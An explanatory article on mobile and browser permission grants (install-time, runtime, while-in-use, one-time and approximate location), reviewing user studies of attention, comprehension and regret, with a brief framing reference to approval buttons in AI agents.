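# Install-time, runtime and one-time permission grants on phones and in browsers, and what they teach about approvals for AI agents

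## What is a permission grant, and in what ways can it be limited?

A permission is a platform's authorisation for a program to use a protected resource or capability, such as a phone's location, contacts or camera. The platform may be an operating system, such as Android or iOS, or a web browser, such as Chrome. Most people know permissions from a small dialog with two or three buttons, where answering yes creates a permission grant. Over about fifteen years, phones and browsers have changed when they ask, how long a grant lasts and how much it covers, and researchers have studied how people answer. Similar choices now appear in AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task by choosing and using tools. Their requests offer buttons such as "allow once", "allow for this session" and "always allow".

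### The sandbox and the parties to a request

Permissions matter because programs on these platforms start with few powers. On a traditional desktop computer, a program inherits all the privileges of the person who runs it (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, *How to Ask For Permission*, 2012), so ransomware can encrypt every file the user can open without breaking the system's rules. Phones instead put each app in a sandbox, a confined space in which it can use its own files and little else. Android gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart (Android Open Source Project, *Application Sandbox*). Without further permission, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone. On iOS, a third-party app can access information other than its own only through services the system provides (Apple, *Security of runtime process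 in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*).

Similarly, a web page cannot switch on the camera until the user agrees in a browser prompt near the address bar. Because the browser is also a program that needs permission from the operating system, a website's request for location can require two permissions. Chrome for Developers' *Changes to location permissions in Chrome on Windows* describes one for the website within Chrome and one for Chrome within Windows.

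In practice, a grant is an entry in a list that the platform keeps. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, who help build Android at Google, describe how Android checks for a grant in *The Android Platform Security Model* (2019). When an app calls the location service, the service looks up whether that app's user ID holds the location permission. They also explain that the user, the developer and the platform must all agree to an action before it happens. They call this multi-party consent, using "consent" to mean a technical signal of intent, not the legal standard.

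Users and developers want different things from a permission request. Users want to get on with a task, and few open an app to make a security decision. It is also in their interest to grant no more access than the task needs. Developers want the access and have reason to fear a refusal. On iOS, an app cannot show the location dialog again after the user chooses "Don't Allow", so *What's New in Core Location*, Apple's 2019 talk on its location software, advised developers to ask when users would "be most favorably disposed to granting it".

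Google and Apple need to keep both users and developers on their platforms. Mayrhofer and colleagues want Android to be useful to ordinary users and attractive to developers, and they list practices that follow from this, including asking users seldom and never leaving a hard technical problem to them. Android therefore handles many requests without a dialog. It grants low-risk permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, automatically at installation. It shows a dialog for riskier ones, such as reading the calendar. For a few very powerful permissions, an app cannot show a dialog, and the user has to turn them on in the settings.

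The platform also enforces the rules it is a party to. Mayrhofer and colleagues concede that this looks like too much power in one place, but reply that Android consists of separate components that limit each other's power. That is a fair answer to concerns about a faulty or hijacked component, but a weaker one to concerns about Google's own interests, since Google designs the components.

### One weather app, five grants

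Suppose a weather app wants the phone's location so that it can show the local forecast.

Android up to version 5.1 requested location access in an install-time list of everything the developer had declared. Users had to accept the whole list before installing the app, or give up the app. Few people paid these lists much attention. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026) note in their research survey, *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, that users also couldn't revoke location access alone later. Once installed, the app could read the phone's location whenever it ran.

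With a runtime prompt, the developer still declares the permission in the manifest, a file that ships with the app, but the declaration alone no longer gives access. *Request runtime permissions*, a page in Google's Android Developers guidance, describes the sequence. The user does something that needs the location, say by tapping "local forecast". The app's code checks for an existing grant, finds none and calls the system. The system, not the app, shows the dialog and then returns the user's answer to the app. If the user refuses, the app should keep working as well as it can. A weather app, for example, might let the user type the name of a town. If the user agreed on Android 6 to 9, the app got a standing grant, one that lasts until someone or something revokes it. This grant also covered background access, so the app could read the location hours later, when the user was no longer using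 it.

A while-in-use grant stops an app from reading the phone's location at three in the morning, provided that "in use" has a definite meaning. On Android, an app is in use when it is visible on the screen or running a task in the background under a permanent notification. On iOS, it is in use while it is on the screen, for a few seconds afterwards, and in the background as long as a blue indicator shows. Before iOS 13, apps with this grant could not use some location services, such as the one that reports when a phone enters a chosen area. They can now use every location service, but iOS withholds the reports while the app is not in use, so the limit depends on whether the user can tell that the app is running rather than on which service the developer calls.

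Our weather app may also need location access in the background, for instance to send a hail warning as the phone moves into a storm. This requires "always" access, an option Apple removed from the first dialog in iOS 13. If the developer requests "always" and the user picks the while-in-use option, iOS holds back the background reports and later, when the user does not seem busy, asks whether to extend the grant.

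A one-time grant gives the app the same access as a while-in-use grant but expires soon after the user leaves the app. On iOS, the app's permission status then returns to "not determined", so the app may ask again. A one-time grant suits a traveller who wants to check one town's forecast once. Google staff told Android Central, a news site, that someone using a chat app may want to send a friend their location once without letting the app track them afterwards.

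Finally, a grant can limit how precise the data is. A weather app can work with an approximate location, because a forecast hardly changes from one street to the next. Google's *Approximate location sharing gives you more control over your location data*, which announced the option for websites in Chrome on Android, uses local weather as its example. On an iPhone, an app with an approximate-location grant receives a circle that contains the phone's true position. According to Apple's *What's new in location*, a talk about iOS 14, the system snaps the position to a larger region and recomputes it about four times an hour. It does not add random noise, because someone could work back from noisy readings to the real place. The region typically measures about five kilometres, but ranges from a couple in a dense city to ten or a little more in the countryside.

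Android long approximated a user's location with a fixed grid of squares two kilometres wide. In thinly populated areas, a square may contain only a handful of people, so it does little to hide who the user is. Android 17 therefore enlarges the area where fewer people live (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026, *Redefining Location Privacy*).

### The five respects in which grants differ

Permission grants differ in when the user is asked, how long the permission lasts, which data it covers, under what conditions it applies and how it ends.

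| Grant | When the question comes | How long a yes lasts | Which data | Conditions | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time list (Android up to 5.1) | Before installation, together with all other permissions | As long as the app stays on the phone | Location, as the developer declared it | None | The user removes the app |
| Runtime prompt (Android 6 to 9) | While the app runs, usually at first need | Until someone revokes it | Location, as the developer declared it | None | The user revokes it in settings |
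| While-in-use grant | While the app runs | Until someone or something revokes it | Precise or approximate location | The app is visibly in use | The user revokes it, or the platform does after long disuse |
| One-time grant | Again in each new period of use | The current use | Precise or approximate location | The app is visibly in use | It lapses by itself |
| Approximate-location grant | In the same dialog as the choice of duration | As long as the user chooses | An area some kilometres across | As the user chooses | As the chosen duration dictates |

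A grant's duration is easy to confuse with its conditions. A while-in-use grant applies only while the app is in use, but it is still a standing grant. Someone who chooses it to get one weather forecast also gives the app access to their location every time they open it later.

The five respects can also vary separately. Apple's engineer described location access on iOS 14 as having two dimensions, the "what circumstances" and the "how much", and a user can change either without changing the other. An app can even have grants with different limits at the same time. For example, a weather app may hold a standing grant for approximate location and request the exact position for a single session when the user opens a street-level rain map.

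"Which data" also covers the actions that a grant allows, and dialogs can be vague about these. Android bundles related permissions into groups and shows only the group's name. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025), a dissertation on runtime permissions, points out that reading the address book and changing it both belong to "contacts". A grant can also limit one kind of detail without limiting another. Apple's engineer gave the example of two apps that log a person's visits. The app with full accuracy learns that he reached Apple's headquarters at 10:08, while the app with reduced accuracy learns only that he reached somewhere in Cupertino, but still gets the exact time.

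The user, the platform or the developer can end a grant. Since Android 11, the system has reset an app's sensitive permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months, and since Android 13, developers have been able to revoke permissions their app no longer needs. Upgrading the platform does not necessarily end old grants. According to the Android Open Source Project, when phones were upgraded from Android 5 to Android 6, apps kept the permissions they had received at installation until the user revoked them in the settings.

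Refusals also vary in how long they last. iOS does not show an app's location dialog again after one refusal. Android 11 and later stop showing the dialog for a permission after a person refuses it twice. In browsers, a person can grant or deny a request, dismiss the prompt for the time being, or ignore it and keep reading, because it usually does not block the page.

### How the options arrived

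In 2012, according to Felt and colleagues, Android presented 124 permissions in install-time warnings, while iOS used runtime dialogs for two, location and notifications. Android moved to runtime prompts with version 6, which Elbitar dates to October 2015. Mayrhofer and colleagues write that Google made the change because it had realised that users were not equipped to make decisions about permissions at installation.

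Phones gained finer choices in 2019 and 2020. Apple (2019) previewed iOS 13 on 3 June 2019, for release that autumn, with a new "Allow Once" option for location. The iPhone already offered while-in-use access. Android 10 added while-in-use access for location in 2019, and Android 11 extended it to the camera and microphone in 2020.

Android gained one-time grants in Android 11, although Solanki and colleagues date them to Android 10. Google's own documentation, Android Developers, describes the "Only this time" option as new in Android 11, and The Next Web's *Google introduces one-time location access for apps in Android 11* (2020) reported it on 19 February 2020, the day the first preview of that version came out.

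In 2020, iOS 14 let iPhone users share only their approximate location with an app, and Android 12 gave users the same choice a year later. Android 14 added the option to grant access only to selected photos and videos.

Ordinary web pages have no installation step, so browsers have always asked at runtime, and their recent changes concern other ways of limiting a grant. In January 2026 Chrome added a page element for location requests. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes how the element ties the request to a user's action rather than to a script that runs by itself. Two months later Google announced a similar location button for apps on Android 17.

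Chrome on Android began to offer approximate location in May 2026, as Android Authority's *Chrome finally lets you tell websites to ease off the stalking* (2026) reported, about six years after iOS did so for apps. The web's location standard had no approximate mode, according to the trade site PPC Land, so Chrome blurs the position before the page receives it. Caceres (2026) noted in *Geolocation*, in the public bug tracker of WebKit, Safari's engine, that a proposal to add such a mode to the standard, with a separate permission, was under discussion in April 2026.

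### Satisficing, habituation and contextual integrity

Whether any of these options helps depends on how people answer permission requests, which researchers often explain using three terms. One is satisficing, which means answering by a quick cue without working through the question. For example, a person standing in the rain might tap the top button because it makes the forecast appear. Felt and colleagues take the idea from a model of how people answer survey questions. In that model, the alternative is optimising, which means reading the question, recalling what one knows and deciding by one's own beliefs.

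Habituation is declining attention to a notice after repeated exposure to it. It can spread to similar-looking notices. Felt and colleagues argue that people who had learned to click past software licence agreements brought the habit to Android's install-time lists. Habituation leads to satisficing, but a hurried person can satisfice at the first dialog they see. Showing fewer dialogs should reduce habituation, but it may do nothing for someone in a hurry.

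Contextual integrity, a theory that Solanki and colleagues credit to Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of data is acceptable when it fits the expectations of its setting. A weather app meets those expectations when it sends a phone's location to a forecasting service, but not when it sends the same coordinates to an advertising broker. The user may have tapped the same button in both cases. Limits in the five respects restrict what the app can collect, and a one-time or approximate grant leaves less data for the broker to buy, but none of these limits controls where the data go once the app has them.

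## Did people read and understand install-time lists, and what was proposed instead?

Most people who installed Android apps in 2011 did not look at the permission list, and those who did often misread it. In the Android Market, Google's app store at the time, pressing "Download" on an app's page opened a second page with the app's permissions and a button to continue.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes three layers of text on this page. A large heading gave a general category, such as "Your personal information". A smaller label beneath it gave the specific permission, such as "Read contact data". Tapping the label opened a longer explanation, which sometimes included an example of how a malicious app could abuse the access. *A Conundrum of Permissions* (Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues, 2012) adds that the page had no cancel button, so users could refuse the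 list, and with it the app, only by pressing the phone's back or home button. Anyone who double-tapped the install button skipped the page and accepted the list without seeing it.

Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, but Pew Research Center (2015) later found that the average app required only five. Repetition was probably a bigger problem than the length of the lists, since users saw one for about 90% of apps. The lists were important because Google did not review apps before they went on sale.

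### Attention, comprehension and behaviour

Felt and colleagues started from a model used in research on warnings, in which a warning works only if a person notices it, understands it, believes it, cares about it and acts on it. A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. The researchers tested three of these steps (attention, comprehension and behaviour) in two studies designed to check each other's results.

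In September 2011 they advertised an online survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offering a free song as a reward, and kept 308 valid responses. In October they met 25 Android users in a coffee shop in the San Francisco Bay Area. They introduced themselves as computer science students and did not reveal that they studied security. Participants used their own phones to install a parking app and then a coupon app, and described what they were considering as they chose the coupon app. After a participant passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked what had been on it.

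| Step | Online survey (308 people) | Laboratory study (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% included permissions | Of 24 people, 4 (17%) looked at the list, 10 (42%) knew of it but did not look, and 10 (42%) did not know it existed |
| Comprehension | Of 302 people, 8 (3%) answered all three multiple-choice questions correctly | Asked to explain the permissions of an app they used, people got 39% right on average, and 6 (24%) got at least 70% right |
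| Behaviour | 57% said they had at some time rejected an app because of its permissions | 5 (20%) said so and could give details |

The two 17% figures are less precise than their exact agreement suggests. One relies on people's memories, and the other represents only four people, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 37%. Together they are good evidence that only a minority looked at the permissions, but they don't establish how large that minority was. The 42% who did not know about the permissions were ten people, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%.

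Some people had learned to ignore the list. Three of the ten people who knew about it but ignored it said they used to read it and had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, until she saw how many did. Two others had never read the page because they mistook it for legal terms.

The quiz gave each person three questions, drawn at random from eleven. One question showed the heading "Services that cost you money" with the label "Directly call phone numbers", and asked what the permission allowed an app to do. Thirty people selected the right answer, which was to place phone calls, and 27 selected "Charge purchases to your credit card". Only 16 of the 83 people in the analysis selected the right answer and nothing else.

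The researchers suspected that people were reading the large heading and skipping the label. The laboratory study supports this. Participants described a permission too broadly 29% of the time, and the heading could explain all but three of these errors. For example, one participant saw "Personal information" above the contacts permission and concluded that the app could read his passwords.

The 3% figure makes comprehension look worse than it was. An answer counted as correct only if the person ticked every right option and no wrong one, and seven of the eleven questions had more than one right option. Still, 53% of answers included at least one right option. But partial understanding can still lead to a bad decision. The researchers asked laboratory participants whether the app they had just discussed could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 were right, about what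 guessing would produce. Of the four whose app did have this permission, three said that it could not send messages. Eleven people wrongly said that their app could send them, including one with some experience of Android development. He did not know whether sending texts needed its own permission, so he could not conclude anything from its absence.

The survey probably overstated how often people acted on the lists. It asked about rejecting apps after a quiz about permissions, and it listed the "yes" options first. In the laboratory, where interviewers asked for details, the share who had rejected an app was much lower. Two of the five people who gave details had done very badly on comprehension, so people sometimes rejected apps for mistaken reasons. Only two of the 25 participants paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever cancelled an installation because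 of them.

Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle in the summer of 2011 and got a different impression of how much attention people paid to the permission lists. Many participants said they regularly read or skimmed them. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than watching people install an app, and Kelley and colleagues themselves concluded that people largely ignored the lists.

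Its evidence on comprehension is more useful. The interviewers showed participants ten permissions and asked them to explain each one as if to a less technical friend. No one understood all ten, and most people just repeated the words on the label. For "read phone state and identity", most understood that the app could tell when they were on a call, but few realised that it also received the phone's unique identifiers, which many advertising packages used. One person wondered whether "coarse (network-based) location" had to do with roaming.

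All 20 interview participants believed, or at least hoped, that someone at Android checked apps before they went on sale. Some imagined checks for viruses, copyright violations and even ease of use. This belief may be one reason people don't read the permission list, since it gives them little reason to study even a clear one.

### Clearer text, cartoon eyes and better timing

Felt and colleagues recommended rewording the warnings to describe risks instead of resources, for instance by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They also wanted new category headings and no warnings for harmless permissions.

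Benton, Camp and Garg (2013), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, tested an extra explanation of app permissions. They built a copy of the Android Market with nine invented apps and asked 185 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to choose which ones to install. After the normal permission screen, half of the participants also saw a short notice explaining what the app could do with its permissions. The notice had no significant effect on how many people refused an app over its permissions. Afterwards, everyone saw the notice for each app they had installed and could say whether they would now uninstall it. People who had already seen the notice said its contents were new to them.

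The permissions an app requested also made little difference. Two of the invented apps gave the same weather forecast, but one also requested access to text messages, contacts, phone calls and the memory card. The researchers found no significant difference in how people treated the two. The number of downloads shown beside an app did make a difference, which was significant for three of the nine. Participants did better on this study's quiz, with 57.8% of answers correct, but they had all seen the explanations by then.

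In a second experiment, with 177 usable responses, Benton and colleagues tested a picture of cartoon eyes, which the instructions described as a sign that an app could reach sensitive data. When the eyes appeared on every app, people refused more apps because of permissions than when no app had them. When the eyes appeared only on the safe apps, people refused more of the safe apps. But when they appeared only on the risky apps, where they belonged, refusals did not change. The researchers could not explain this and declined to recommend the eyes without further experiments. The result could be due to chance, since the 177 people were split into four groups. People may also have been less careful than they would be with their own phones, because they were choosing imaginary apps in a simulated store.

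Timing may matter more than wording. People saw the permission list only after they had picked an app. Kelley and others later tested a short "Privacy Facts" display that people saw while they were still choosing, with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online (*Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, 2013). The display helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions, according to a summary by IGERT, a US research-training programme. It was both earlier and clearer than the permission list, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from timing.

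Google Play still has a permission list, behind a "See More" link. It also has a "data safety" section, where developers describe their data practices in everyday categories. Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, showed 190 US Android users a simulated store page and asked which kinds of data an app might collect. When using the permission list, 37.1% scored at least 80%, compared with 75.8% when using the data safety section. The two sections had different numbers of correct answers, which may account for part of the gap.

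The list did make people worry, though. Help Net Security's *Google Play Store's privacy practices still confuse Android users* attributes this to permissions that seemed out of place and to a common belief that an app needs every permission on its list to run. That belief was correct in 2011, but it doesn't hold for the runtime permissions Android uses now.

### Could an attentive minority protect everyone else?

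Felt and colleagues still saw some potential value in the lists. Five of their 25 participants both knew about permissions and scored at least 70% on comprehension. If such people wrote reviews warning about suspicious requests, others could benefit without reading the lists themselves. Such warnings would have an audience, since 71% of survey respondents had looked at reviews before their last download. Six laboratory participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news reports.

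A good warning in a review can change decisions. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Supporting Privacy-Conscious App Update Decisions with User Reviews*, ran a field experiment with 96 people who thought they were testing a battery monitor. The monitor displayed fake update notices for Google Maps or the game Candy Crush Saga. Some notices listed a new permission, such as camera access, while others quoted a user complaining about the same access. Of the people who saw a complaint, 47.3% refused the update, compared with 26.5% of those who saw the permission. But the researchers chose the complaints and displayed them prominently, whereas in a real store someone has to write the review and other people have to find it.

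Few app reviews mention permissions, security or privacy. Ha and Wagner (2013), in *Do Android users write about electric sheep*, read a sample of Google Play reviews by hand and found that 1% mentioned permissions. *An Empirical Study on User Reviews Targeting Mobile Apps' Security & Privacy* (2020) found that 0.5% of about 2.2 million reviews concerned security or privacy. Nguyen, Derr and colleagues, in *Short Text, Large Effect*, used an automatic classifier on 4.5 million reviews of very popular apps and found 5,527 about security or privacy, or about one in 800.

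Even so, these few reviews may influence developers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the more of them a version of an app received, the more likely the next version was to handle privacy better. This is a correlation, and developers might have fixed the problems anyway, but it suggests that a complaint can help people who never read it. They also found that versions with runtime prompts drew 1.46 times as many such reviews as versions with install-time lists, apparently because people have to notice a request before they can complain about it, and the lists were easy to miss.

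Even an attentive reader could learn from a list only what an app was able to do, and Android gave her no way to check what it actually did. Researchers had tools that could check, but the five competent participants in the 2011 study were unlikely to use them because none had formal technical training. The attentive minority could therefore point out an odd request but could rarely tell whether it was harmful.

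### Choosing a mechanism for each permission

Research on install-time lists helped bring about Android's switch to runtime prompts, according to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), but Felt and her colleagues had proposed something else. In the slides for their talk on *How to Ask for Permission*, they answered the question of whether runtime or install-time requests are better with "Wrong question!" Install-time lists don't show why an app requests access, but runtime dialogs interrupt people who are busy with something else. The slides cite an earlier study in which 95% of participants consented to fake security dialogs on Windows.

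Their proposal was to choose a mechanism separately for each permission, with a procedure that tries the least demanding ones first:

1. Can the user undo the action with little effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If not, would abuse be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. If not, does the user normally start the action? If so, use trusted UI.
4. If not, can the user alter the action before it happens? If so, use trusted UI.
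5. If not, must the action work without the user's immediate approval? If so, use an install-time warning. Otherwise, use a runtime dialog.

Trusted UI (user interface) is a control that the platform draws, and using it in the ordinary way also grants the app access. Felt and colleagues describe three kinds. A chooser lets the user pick items, such as photos, and gives the app only those. A review screen shows what the app is about to do, such as add an event to the calendar, and lets the user edit it first. With an embedded button, the app reserves a space on its own screen and the platform draws a "send" or "record" button there. The app cannot alter or fake the control, so a press on it is good evidence of what the user wants. People also have a reason to pay attention to the control, because it is part of their task.

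The procedure automatically grants permission to vibrate the phone, for example. A vibration can't be undone, so the permission fails the first test, but an app that abuses it is only a nuisance. To judge which abuses are only a nuisance, the designers relied on a survey of 3,115 smartphone users, who rated how upset they would be if each of 99 things happened to them. *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (Felt, Egelman and Wagner, 2012) describes the survey. Automatic grants should also leave a trace, so that a user can find out which app is responsible and remove it.

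Microphone recording is different because a user cannot undo a recording that an app has already sent, and secret recording is worse than annoying. But people usually start a recording themselves, so the third test leads to trusted UI, such as a record button that the platform draws.

The researchers kept install-time warnings, which they otherwise rank last, for cases like a security app that deletes all text messages from a stolen phone. The deletion is serious and permanent, and the owner, who no longer has the phone, can't press anything on it to start the deletion, edit what will be deleted, or approve a dialog. Only an install-time warning can get consent in advance.

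Many answers depend on what the platform's designers can build. Even for taking photos, a simple embedded button doesn't suit every app. A cycling app may take pictures at regular intervals during a ride without anyone pressing a button, and an app that previews a sepia filter needs the camera's images before the user presses one. The researchers proposed a video button with a flashing notice for the first app and a special preview window for the second. Developers may also avoid trusted UI if they have an alternative. Android already let apps send text messages through a trusted screen, but developers often chose the permission with an install-time warning, perhaps because they preferred their own design.

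Felt and colleagues combined the permissions of several phone platforms and Mozilla's web interface into a list of 83. They assigned 55% to automatic grants, 23% to trusted UI, 16% to runtime dialogs and 6% to install-time warnings. The slides list 76 permissions, split 60%, 21%, 11% and 7% in the same order. The assignment involves judgement, but in both versions more than three quarters of permissions would not need to interrupt the user with a dialog or warning.

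The researchers checked by hand how their system would affect the 20 most popular free iPhone apps. The apps would show an average of 0.25 runtime dialogs each, and none would show more than one. These were presumably requests for location, since iOS had dialogs only for location and notifications, and the proposal grants notifications automatically. The average app would contain 0.6 trusted controls. Most apps already used suitable controls, and only three would need changes.

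The test was small and favoured the procedure, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it preliminary. They designed the procedure mainly for platforms that do not review apps, but tried it on apps from Apple's store, which does review them. Popular apps are also less likely than obscure ones to abuse an automatic grant. Above all, the researchers counted dialogs and did not watch anyone answer them, so they showed that a platform could ask much less often, but not that people would read the few remaining requests.

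## Did runtime prompts lead to better decisions?

Runtime prompts gave people a choice that install-time lists did not, and many people used it. There is much less evidence that they understood what they were choosing.

Since Android 6, people have been able to deny an app one group of sensitive permissions, such as contacts or microphone, and still use the app.

The change took years to reach every app. Apps built for older versions of Android still received all their permissions at installation, even on a new phone. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that 61.8% of 4,636 Android users whose settings were collected in 2018 had at least one such app. Developers had updated 28 of the 40 most common ones in the previous three months without adopting runtime prompts. In a separate survey of 180 Android users, 38.3% wrongly believed that such an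 app would ask again once they opened it. Google Play later stopped accepting new apps and updates built for those older versions, and Android 10 let users review an old app's permissions when they first opened it.

A decision can be better in that the person pays more attention to the request, understands it better, gives an answer that fits their own wishes, or is less likely to regret it. These don't always go together. For example, someone can fully understand a request and still grant it against their wishes because their job requires the app.

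### Attention and reasons

For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants installed an app on their own phones that detected each answer to a permission dialog and asked for the reasons right after, a method called experience sampling. The researchers, three of whom worked at Google, presented the project as a study of app use and did not mention privacy until the final survey.

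Participants made 2,676 permission decisions and granted 84% of the requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. Almost half of the participants (49%) refused at least one request.

People could tick several reasons for each answer. For 68% of grants, people said they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission. For 10%, they wanted the permission screen to go away, and for 2% they did not know they had granted anything. The most common reason for refusing, at 41%, was that the app shouldn't need the permission. Almost as often, people refused because they could grant it later. An install-time list did not let people refuse a permission and grant it later.

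Runtime prompts have almost certainly made permission requests harder to miss. In the 2011 laboratory study by Felt and her colleagues, 10 of 24 people did not know that the install-time list existed, whereas a dialog that blocks the app is hard to overlook. It is less clear how carefully people consider the dialog. The survey that asked people about their runtime decisions did not measure whether they read the text. They chose their reasons from a menu, and some may have said they wanted a feature because that sounds better than wanting the dialog to go away. Answering questions about earlier decisions may also have made people more careful with later ones, although the researchers tried to limit this by asking about at most three decisions a day.

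### What people thought they were granting

Shen and colleagues tested understanding more directly by showing 359 smartphone users, about half on Android and half on iOS, the dialogs for four randomly drawn permission groups. For each one, people ticked everything they thought an app could do once they had allowed the request. Only 6.1% ticked every correct option and no wrong one on all four questions.

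This was a demanding test, and the overall figure of 6.1% does not show the large differences between permissions. On Android, an average of about 38% of the answers for each group were completely right.

| Permission group on Android | Completely right answers | A common mistake or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.5% | 10% did not tick that the app could read their location |
| Camera | 55.7% | 41% thought the app could also read stored pictures and videos |
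| Phone | 10.3% | Only 24% knew the app could read the phone's unique identifier |
| Contacts | 8.3% | Only 24% knew the app could read their Google account's email address |
| Call log | 8.3% | 39% thought the app could also read their contacts |

Many of these mistakes come from the wording. In the dialog for the phone group, users chose whether to let the app "make and manage phone calls", with no hint that this included access to an identifier that can be used for tracking. The old install-time list was hard to follow, but it did have a line for "read phone state and identity". Android 6 moved the request to a more useful moment but made the text shorter and vaguer.

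In the 2011 survey by Felt and her colleagues, 3% of people answered all three questions correctly. That figure is not comparable with the newer one, which is based on four questions and covers different permissions. Still, the newer result gives no reason to think that asking at runtime solved the problem of people not understanding permissions.

Better wording can help. About 83% of the iPhone users knew that an app with "always" access to their location could read it in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 study in which only 17% knew that background apps could have the same powers as apps on the screen. They credit the newer dialog, which also offered access "only while in use", so users could infer what "always" meant. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

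Shen and colleagues also looked for information that might help people decide. They showed 1,200 people requests from three invented apps, including a restaurant guide that asked for access to their contacts. People answered each request, saw an extra message and answered again. They rated messages about background access the most helpful. On a scale from −2 to +2, a warning that the app would use the data in the background scored 1.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for a message that only 10% of other users had granted the request.

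A helpful message does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In all three scenarios, more Android users reversed a grant because of a poor star rating than because of the warning about background access. When an app for paying utility bills requested location, 61% of those who had first said yes changed their minds after seeing the poor rating, and 29% did after seeing the background warning. Each percentage is based on at most 50 people. A star rating is a poor guide to whether a bill-paying app needs its users' location, so some of these changes of mind were probably not improvements.

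### Expected and unexpected requests

If people consider a request, their answer should depend on whether it makes sense to them. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who ran a similar research app on their own phones for 30 days. Across about 36,000 recorded decisions, they refused 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in the smaller American study.

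After about three in ten decisions, the app asked whether the person had expected the request. People refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. In a statistical model that accounted for country, type of permission, privacy attitudes and other factors, the odds of refusal were about 3.4 times as high for unexpected requests (the coefficient was 1.216, and *e* to the power of 1.216 is about 3.4).

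This result is less certain because people reported their expectations after answering the request, and someone who has just refused a request may be more likely to call it unexpected. The researchers also asked people, right after they installed an app, to pick the permissions they thought it required. People later refused 14.2% of the requests they had not predicted and 10.2% of those they had, a gap of only four percentage points.

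Cao and colleagues attribute the larger gap at runtime to what people learn from using an app. In a quarter of the decisions for which they had answers from both installation and runtime, the person had not predicted the request at installation but was not surprised when it came. The explanation is plausible, but some people may have been rationalising after the fact.

The predictions at installation are also good evidence for asking later. For each of the six most requested permissions, people mostly predicted requests that never came. They correctly predicted a request in only 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the permission. Some of the missing requests may have belonged to features that nobody opened during the month. Even so, people who have just installed an app seem to have little idea what it will ask for, and with an install-time list they had to judge its requests at that moment.

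The available options did not always match what people wanted to grant. For 24% of grants, people would have preferred a temporary one, which Android did not offer at the time. They wanted this more often when they felt uncomfortable about the grant. About 11% of participants had Android 10, which let them allow location access only while the app was in use, and they chose this option for two thirds of their location grants. Many grants on earlier versions were therefore probably broader than people wanted. People who approve the first request may also not want some later uses of the same data.

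### Does discomfort mean regret?

Right after each grant, Bonné and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I don't mind giving" the app this access. People disagreed 10% of the time. The researchers describe the other 90% as comfortable decisions, although that includes cases where people neither agreed nor disagreed.

The results looked much worse at the end of the six weeks. People were at most "slightly comfortable" with 44% of the grants that the final survey covered, including 29% with which they were "not at all comfortable". But the two sets of answers do not cover the same decisions, so the difference between them does not show that people came to regret many of their choices.

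For the final survey, the researchers chose up to four apps on each person's phone, one each with access to location, contacts, phone and storage. Some people had installed these apps before the study began, and phones upgraded from Android 5 kept their old grants, so some of the permissions may never have involved a runtime prompt. The researchers also phrased the questions as hypotheticals. They asked how comfortable people would be if an app knew, for example, who was calling them, without mentioning that the app already had this access. They asked about specific data too, such as the pictures on the phone in a question about storage.

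The 29% is therefore better evidence of misunderstanding than of regret. Someone who took "storage" to mean that an app could save its own files may well dislike the idea of the app looking through their photos. The differences between permissions fit this explanation. Storage caused the most discomfort, averaging 3.41 on a five-point scale, and location, which Shen's respondents understood best, caused the least, averaging 2.77.

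Shen and colleagues found something closer to regret when they interviewed 20 smartphone users. Asked to look through their permission settings, five quickly found access they had not expected, and one wanted to know why WhatsApp had their location. Only two of the 20 said they checked these settings regularly, so most unwanted grants would probably have stayed in place.

### Choices made before the prompt appears

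Some people have more or less decided whether to grant a permission before they see a dialog. *From Discovery to Decisions* (Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 19 American Android users about how they find, choose and set up apps. It describes four common ways people come to grant a permission.

People who install an app on a friend's recommendation often assume that the friend has already checked it. Others need an app for their bank, their employer or their child's sports team, and feel they cannot refuse its requests. Some install apps for coupons or other rewards. One woman gave a receipt-scanning app the access it requested in return for gift cards, even though she had already been affected by a data breach. People who sideload apps, installing them from outside the official store, know about the risk and accept it for a feature they want.

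The prompt still played a part, since 14 of the 19 people interviewed said they considered whether a request matched the app's purpose. One deleted the app for an ear-cleaning camera because it requested access to her contacts as well as the camera. Another gave a digital picture frame access to his photos for ten minutes at a time and then cancelled the access. Only three described allowing requests almost automatically. But the researchers relied on what people remembered rather than watching them answer prompts, and while 19 interviews can show that people decide in these ways, they are too few to show how common each way is.

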